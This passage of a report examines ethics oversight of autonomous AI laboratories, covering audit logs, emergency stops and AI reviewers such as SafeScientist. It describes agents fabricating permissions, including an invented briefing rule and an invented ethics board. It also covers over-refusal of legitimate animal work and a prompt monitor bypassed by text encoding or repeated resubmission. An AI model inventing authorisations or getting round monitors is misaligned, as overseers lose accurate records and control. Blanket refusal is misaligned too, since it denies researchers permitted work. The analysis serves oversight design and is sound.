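A committee will need a record of what the system actually did, whatever people approved beforehand. King warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and calls for complete provenance, meaning a full history of where each result came from. A complete log for the committee would include each proposal, the version of the model that made it, the screening result, the name of anyone who approved it and what the instruments did.

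Small details, such as which instrument ran an experiment, can matter. If an instrument is busy, AutoDNA can switch to another that does the same job and rewrite the control code to suit it. Without a record of the switch, an investigator who later found that one machine had been overheating samples could not tell which experiments it had spoiled.

A log can also be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of automated biology. If a pipette tip is blocked, the software may record a transfer that never happened. An independent measurement, such as weighing the container before and after, would reveal the mistake. The institution should keep its own copy of the log where neither the agent nor the research team can change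 it. In studies of people, the log may contain private messages, so the committee should also decide who can read it and for how long.

Few people will ever read a log with 11,382 entries, but an auditor could check 300 at random. If 1% of the operations had gone wrong, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only a single operation had gone wrong, the chance would be less than 3%. Random checks usually catch recurring problems but would probably miss a single disastrous event, so the auditor should also read every entry that involved an alarm, an override or a limit.

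Software can help overseers find patterns in an AI system's research. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool for overseeing AI systems that do research on computers. Pal and Mueller tried it on FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours. The tool shows which weaknesses recur across the papers and how the topics change over time, so that experts can decide what to read. In the 103 papers they studied, those with low scores were especially likely to have poor comparisons with existing methods and missing statistical checks.

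The scores came from an automated reviewer, which put about three-quarters of the papers in the same one-point band. Scores that close together are little help in choosing which papers to examine. Pal and Mueller also warn that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review and cannot fully assess ethical consequences. A committee could still use such a tool to spot, for example, a series of experiments in which more and more participants left early, and then have a person find out why.

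The auditor should not work for the team that runs the system. In the Zurich experiment, only the researchers checked the comments, and the moderators learned of it too late to stop it.

### Stopping the machine safely

An audit finds problems afterwards, but some must be stopped immediately. Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine but not always the safest, because a robot arm may drop what it is holding or a needle may stay in an animal's brain. In a controlled stop, the machine moves to a safe position before switching off. A laboratory usually needs both kinds of stop, because the software that a controlled stop depends on may be causing the problem.

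The protocol should specify what a safe stop means at each stage. For someone halfway through an online study, it might mean ending the session, paying them in full and telling them whom to contact. For an infectious sample, it would mean sealing the container before the robotic arm lets go of it.

The stop should work without the AI system's cooperation and without an internet connection. Staff should practise using it and time the process from the first sign of trouble until everything has stopped. If it took half an hour to reach someone with the authority to stop AutoDNA, the system would carry out about 28 more operations in that time.

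Automated equipment can also injure the people who look after it. According to Sisson, a student at the A-Lab who gets an alert at night can check the laboratory's cameras before trying to fix the fault remotely. But if a technician has an arm inside the machine, out of the camera's view, the student could injure them by restarting it. American workplace rules generally require staff to shut off a machine's power and lock it off before they service it. The technician should carry the only key, so that neither the student nor an AI agent can turn the machine back on.

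Chemical waste is a less obvious danger. Staff usually know what is in the waste when a person has designed the experiment, but if AI agents choose the reagents and change them overnight, whoever empties the waste in the morning may not know what it contains or whether two of the chemicals react. The software should print an up-to-date label and block any step that would combine incompatible chemicals. Workplace safety law covers most of these risks, so an ethics committee only needs to make sure the institution's safety office knows that an AI system is choosing the materials.

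### Reporting what went wrong

Institutions already have to report some accidents, including certain laboratory exposures that the NIH biosafety Guidelines require them to report immediately. They usually do not have to report a breakdown that hurts nobody, but in an automated laboratory it may be the best available warning. AutoDNA had a few equipment failures that needed human help, and the rig in Exin's mouse surgery lost track of its position. Reporting such near misses would help other laboratories that use the same equipment.

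Reports of stopped experiments would also help other laboratories that use the same model. Many laboratories may rely on one commercial language model, so if it misreads a unit of concentration in one laboratory, it may well do so in others. A useful report would name the model and its version, describe the task it was carrying out, and state who or what stopped it. The report should go to the developer as well as the committee, since only the developer can fix the model for everyone.

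Laboratories may hide near misses if each report leads to a suspension. A committee could promise not to punish teams for mistakes they report promptly, unless they were reckless or deliberately broke the protocol. The promise would not have covered the Zurich researchers, who knew they were breaking the forum's rules.

### When the laboratory is in another country

Reporting and stopping are both harder when the people involved are far apart. In the protein experiment, OpenAI was in California and Ginkgo in Massachusetts, so both were at least under US law. AutoDNA's creators hope to offer "science as a service", in which non-specialists send in a request and get back a result, and those customers could be in any country.

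Suppose a researcher in Kenya, employed by a university in Toronto, has an AI agent send experiments to a laboratory in Singapore. The university's committee can order the researcher to stop, but it has no authority over the laboratory. Singapore's authorities can inspect the laboratory but may never have heard of the experiments. A problem at noon in Singapore would occur at midnight in Toronto and early morning in Nairobi.

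A contract could solve much of this by requiring the laboratory to stop when any one of the researcher, the university's committee or the laboratory's own safety staff orders it to, and to restart only when all three agree. The contract could also give the committee access to the logs and name someone on duty at both the laboratory and the university. The laboratory should confirm the approval directly with the committee, because a customer's agent could supply an approval number that is out of date or belongs to another study.

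Contracts bind only those who sign them, and customers who want to avoid screening may turn to laboratories that don't require it. Hopkins discusses the same problem for DNA suppliers. The United States cannot regulate every supplier abroad, but it can require screening from companies that want to sell to American customers, which may lead foreign companies to adopt it without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Funders and large universities could apply similar pressure by sending work only to remote laboratories that screen experiments and accept outside inspection.

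Zou points out, according to 网易科技, that instruments from different manufacturers often use different programming interfaces, and that without a common standard every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project. A committee overseeing five such laboratories might then have to deal with five kinds of log and five ways of stopping an experiment. Any standard for sending commands to instruments should therefore include one command that makes every instrument, whoever made it, stop safely and wait for a person.

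## Can AI systems do part of the ethics review themselves?

AI systems could help with ethics review in three ways. The research agent, which designs and runs the experiments, could decline to run a harmful one. A separate AI reviewer could check the agent's plans before any equipment or platform carries them out. A language model could assist a human committee by summarising protocols and pointing out gaps.

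An AI system's success in one role is weak evidence that it will succeed in the others. For example, an agent that refuses to make nerve gas may still forget to ask participants for consent.

### Research agents that refuse

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for safer research agents, argued that developers should put safeguards ahead of more powerful agents. It suggested three kinds. First, users would need training and a licence, and auditors would check the usage logs. Second, developers would make the agents more aware of risk. Third, someone would oversee how the agents use tools and interpret the results. The paper also noted that a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts, or cause harm without meaning to.

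Much of the later work tests the agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several tests that measure dangerous biological or chemical capabilities, and *SciHazard* (2026) is a more recent test of scientific safety risks. Other tests concern honesty. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), an agent can end a research task by declaring it done or by quitting and admitting that it is not feasible.

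These tests leave out most of what an ethics committee looks for. A request for a nerve gas is obviously alarming, but a study of memory for photographs looks harmless even if nobody has written a consent form. No published test appears to give a research agent a routine study with missing consent, avoidable animal pain or waste running into a stream and count how often it objects. The choice in *SciIntegrity-Bench* would suit such a test, since an agent with no consent form should stop and say so.

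### Noticing harm that nobody mentions

The closest evidence comes from tests about animals outside the laboratory. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for enthusiastic tourists who never mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time, and none of the models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 19%.

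The researchers designed the harmful outing to be the closest match to each request, so a low score partly shows that the agent was doing what the tourist wanted. But a research agent can face the same conflict, because the most informative experiment may also be the cruellest. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described a travel company that cared about people, animals and places. The models could often recognise the harm, but they mostly acted on it only when someone had raised the subject.

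Across the 13 scenarios, they also tended to make better choices when the welfare issue had been discussed more publicly. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. This is a bad sign for research, where a new procedure may cause a kind of suffering that nobody has written about yet.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would use fuel to avoid harming animals. Nine models played a game in which they drove tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used two of about 200 units of fuel. Nearly all the models' tractors avoided rocks, which caused damage, so the models understood the controls.

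When told that the crew's morality would count towards its score, five of the six models given the widest set of tests killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that instruction, all six killed more than 84%. Even with it, two models killed far more animals once the instructions also included four details about how the tractor worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from killing 4% of the animals it met to 39%, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 3% to 18%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect.

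A laboratory agent's instructions are full of operating details, so a committee should ask for tests that use the complete instructions. A good score with a short ethical prompt would be weak evidence. The committee should also test for harm to bystanders, because all nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals.

GPT-5.6 Terra was the gentlest model and the best at harvesting. It killed only three animals, all boars. Its stated reason was that boars were "safe to pass per briefing", but the briefing contained no such rule. jeybird248's *Literature Review* points out that the AI Village's agents had similarly invented an ethics review board. An agent that claims to have permission should therefore have to produce a record that software can check.

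Refusing is also different from recognising a duty. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a test with 26 questions about animal welfare, some of them on research ethics, in which a model scores poorly if it simply refuses to discuss animals. That standard is sensible, because an agent that refuses all work with animals would turn down even a study in which researchers watch birds through binoculars. An agent can recognise a duty without refusing anything, for example by adding pain relief to a surgical plan.

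Refusals also protect subjects only if every available model refuses, and Exin found one that would operate on its mouse.

### Where SafeScientist puts its checks

An AI reviewer does not depend on the research agent's own judgement. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, built a research system with four such checks. (Zhu also worked on the 2024 proposal, and SafeScientist's test set borrows its categories of risk.) They come in this order:

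1. A prompt monitor reads the user's request and can reject it.
2. While several AI agents discuss what to study, another agent watches for unethical suggestions and tries to correct them.
3. A tool monitor looks for unsafe settings when an agent uses a simulated laboratory instrument.
4. An ethics reviewer checks the finished paper against the standards of AI conferences, and the system revises the paper.

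Only the last of these has "ethics reviewer" in its name, and it runs after the experiment is over, when it can still protect readers from a dangerous paper but is too late to protect participants. In an AI-run experiment, the ethics reviewer would have to check each design before it reaches the tools. Zhu and colleagues compared six AI research systems and found that all had some form of ethics review, but only SafeScientist had a defence at the tool stage.

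The system's test set includes 240 risky research tasks, ten for each combination of six scientific fields and four kinds of risk. In some tasks the user wants something harmful and either admits it or hides it behind an academic question. In others the user means well, but the work could have bad consequences or is dangerous to carry out. Another 120 tasks involve 30 simulated instruments.

The main result is a 35% improvement in safety, from 2.45 for two earlier systems to 3.30 for SafeScientist without its prompt monitor. GPT-4o gave these scores, out of 5, for each system's work on 20 risky biology tasks. A version with the monitor scored 4.83, but it rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and every rejection automatically earned a 5. The two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the monitor, so the monitor apparently did nothing to make the accepted work safer.

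GPT-4o was both the judge and the model running SafeScientist, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles. The comparison covered only the literature review and the writing, not the experiments.

Other tests revealed more errors:

- The full prompt monitor rejected 87% of risky requests in plain language, so more than one in eight got through. When the researchers disguised the requests with a simple text encoding, it rejected only 54%.
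- With well-meaning users, agents followed the safety rules in 43% of their uses of instruments. The tool monitor raised this only to 50%.
- With a malicious user, the tool monitor raised the figure from 6% to 48%.

The tool monitor was much better at stopping sabotage than at catching ordinary mistakes, which are probably the more common problem in a university laboratory. The ethics reviewer raised the papers' average ethics score by 44%. Zhu and colleagues also tested malicious agents in the discussion stage, but they describe the scores as placeholders in their caption, so those results deserve little weight.

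Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o. The more lasting problem is that all 240 tasks are risky, so a monitor that rejected every request would have received a perfect safety score. The tests don't measure how many harmless experiments SafeScientist would block.

### What happens with 10,000 designs?

False alarms matter because an AI reviewer would review so many designs. Suppose a research agent proposes 10,000 designs, of which 1% are unacceptable. The reviewer flags 95% of the unacceptable designs and 5% of the acceptable ones. People check every flagged design, and the rest go ahead. If there are two reviewers, a flag from either is enough to send a design to people.

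| Arrangement | Unacceptable designs that go ahead unseen | Acceptable designs sent to people | Total sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One AI reviewer | 5 | 495 | 590 |
| Two whose errors are unrelated | Fewer than 1 | 965 | 1,065 |
| Two that make the same errors | 5 | 495 | 590 |

One reviewer cuts the number of unacceptable designs that go ahead from 100 to five. That is excellent if the remaining five would cause nothing worse than boredom, but the design space should exclude any experiment that could kill a participant.

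Human reviewers would need about 98 hours to check the 590 flagged designs at ten minutes each. About 84% of these designs are acceptable, so the reviewers may get used to approving whatever they see. If they wrongly approved a fifth of the 95 unacceptable designs that the software caught, 19 would go ahead, almost four times as many as the software missed.

The 95% figure also assumes that the agent proposes each design once. Suppose it keeps revising and resubmitting a rejected design, and each version is still unacceptable but has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. The software should count resubmissions and send the whole series to a person after two or three resubmissions.

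### Language models as aids to committees

The third role is less risky because people still make the decision. In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj asked two trained ethicists to review a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos in which children promote beauty products. The researchers then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same task, five times each.

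One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they had only three in common: biased data, privacy and the vulnerability of children. All ten AI reports included those three. All ten also addressed whether the researchers could justify going without consent, which only one of the ethicists had mentioned. Most of the AI reports included data security, which neither ethicist had mentioned.

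No AI report covered the environmental impact of the AI tools or whether the study counted as research on human subjects. One ethicist raised each point. The second omission is surprising, because the answer determines whether a committee has to review the study.

Only two of the ten AI reports mentioned the platforms' own rules, which the University of Zurich's committee had told the researchers to follow when it reviewed the Reddit experiment beforehand. If each report independently has a 20% chance of mentioning an issue, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will mention it. Running a model several times costs little, so a committee that uses a model should run it several times and read the combined list of issues.

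Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested narrower tasks in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*. They had models extract facts from Japanese research documents, ten times for each task. GPT-4o was fully accurate about the study design and the risks and benefits all ten times, and about the aims and background eight times. The older GPT-4 was fully accurate about the aims and background only three times. One person judged the answers and did not compare them with a committee's review.

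The wording of the request also affected which benefits to participants GPT-4o listed. With precise instructions, it listed the same two every time. With an ordinary request, it listed between three and eight, including compensation for health risks and protection of personal data. Those are safeguards, and a committee that counted them as benefits could approve a study whose real benefits did not justify its risks.

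In Britain, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared three AI tools on six clinical trial applications. Each tool answered 32 standard questions about the participant information sheets, and two reviewers judged the answers without knowing which tool had written them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and found more departures from the official guidance.

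*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Pittsburgh in which models checked proposals to the animal committee for common errors before experts reviewed them. On average, at least 80% of the errors the models flagged were real. However, the models had trouble with tables, including those that classify animals' pain and distress, which are probably the part an animal committee most needs to get right.

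None of these studies measured how often a model's verdict agreed with that of a full committee. They also cover only a small part of the work of ethics review. *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* tested ChatGPT on 15 protocols but deliberately limited the assessment to a few features, such as the statistical plan. It cites an analysis in which human reviewers at a large funder made a median of 28 recommendations per protocol.

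### Speed, consistency and coverage

Supporters of AI review usually argue first that it would save time. Boston University completed three-quarters of its full-committee reviews within 41 days in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports proponents' argument that models could catch errors and omissions and leave people more time for difficult questions, as well as critics' worry that commercial ethics committees would put efficiency first.

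Reading applications faster may not shorten the wait by much. Exempt studies face the lightest rules, yet Boston's equivalent figure was 17 days for exempt studies and 11 for expedited ones. Some of the delay presumably comes from paperwork and queues, so a model could help most by flagging missing forms before researchers submit.

Consistency is a better argument for using AI in ethics review. People disagree a great deal, and it seems unfair for a study's approval to depend on who is on the committee. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, three models answered 1,248 questions about medical ethics, and 12 physicians each answered a tenth of them. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, and the physicians 55.9%.

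Models can all agree on a wrong answer, and disagreement among people is useful when it shows a committee that a case is hard. Spirit of Science Policy's *Chat-IRB?*, an interview about language models for ethics review, describes a tool that would prompt a committee to reconsider or justify a decision that departs from its past ones. This could expose unfair treatment, but it could also pressure a committee to repeat an old mistake. The committee should therefore be free to answer that the earlier decision was wrong.

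The best argument for an AI reviewer is that it can check every cycle of a closed-loop experiment. No committee could read 10,000 designs, so without an AI reviewer most would probably get no individual review. Some human-run research has a similar gap in review. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) notes that social scientists in parts of Europe lack access to ethics committees with the right expertise, and presents an AI tool to support them.

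Even complete coverage is limited to what the reviewer can see. A design may be acceptable on paper while the laboratory is too hot or the instructions confuse participants. Fukataki and colleagues acknowledge that AI cannot replace a site visit.

### Blind spots, accountability and missing voices

The most serious objection is that the research agent and the AI reviewer may have the same blind spots. If both run on one company's model, the reviewer may miss the same harms as the agent. Hosseini and colleagues warn of overly favourable feedback loops when the same company's models prepare and review an application. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports that AI reviewers generally give higher scores than people do in scientific peer review, which hints at leniency.

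The 76.8% agreement between models suggests that using a reviewer model from another company may help less than one would hope. A different kind of reviewer would help more. For example, ordinary software can enforce a maximum dose without understanding ethics, and it won't make a language model's mistakes. People should also read a random sample of the designs that the reviewer approved, since otherwise nobody will discover what it misses.

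An AI reviewer also cannot answer for its decisions, because it has nothing to lose. A named person can instead answer for choosing the reviewer, testing it and setting its limits. This works when the AI reviews experiments within a range of designs that a committee has already approved, but not for approving the range itself. Hosseini and colleagues rightly want rules stating that an AI system cannot vote on a committee or count towards its quorum. The same principle suggests giving an AI reviewer more power to stop experiments than to permit them, since a mistaken approval can injure someone and a mistaken pause usually just causes a delay.

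A model also cannot stand in for a committee's outside members. It can write what a worried neighbour of a biosafety laboratory might say, but no real neighbour has agreed to anything or can complain if the laboratory ignores the advice. AI could still make these members more effective. Many protocols are very hard for non-scientists to read, and a plain summary written by AI would let lay members ask better questions. Lay members could also help write the list of harms that an AI reviewer must look for.

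Finally, a model can write a review that looks careful but has little judgement behind it. In Hey and colleagues' study, both models most often listed exactly eight issues, which the researchers suspect reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal's problems. Committees already face the same difficulty with applications. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025), the committee chair Thomas Harter describes receiving protocols that seem partly AI-written and do not sound right or accurate.

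Human reviews can be superficial too. Hosseini and colleagues recall the death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators blamed her death partly on an inadequate search of the literature on the drug's risks. Hosseini and colleagues fear that AI would make such failures more likely by omitting or inventing studies. AI could also prevent some failures if it found an old paper that everyone else had missed and a person then read it.

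Hosseini and colleagues suggest using AI after the committee's human members have finished their review, to look for issues they overlooked. This order makes the members think for themselves first, which should reduce the risk that they lose the skill of reviewing. Each AI comment should quote the passage of the protocol it refers to, so that a member can check it quickly and discard it if it is wrong. The committee should run the model on the institution's own computers, because applications can reveal where animals are housed or which small community is taking part in a study.
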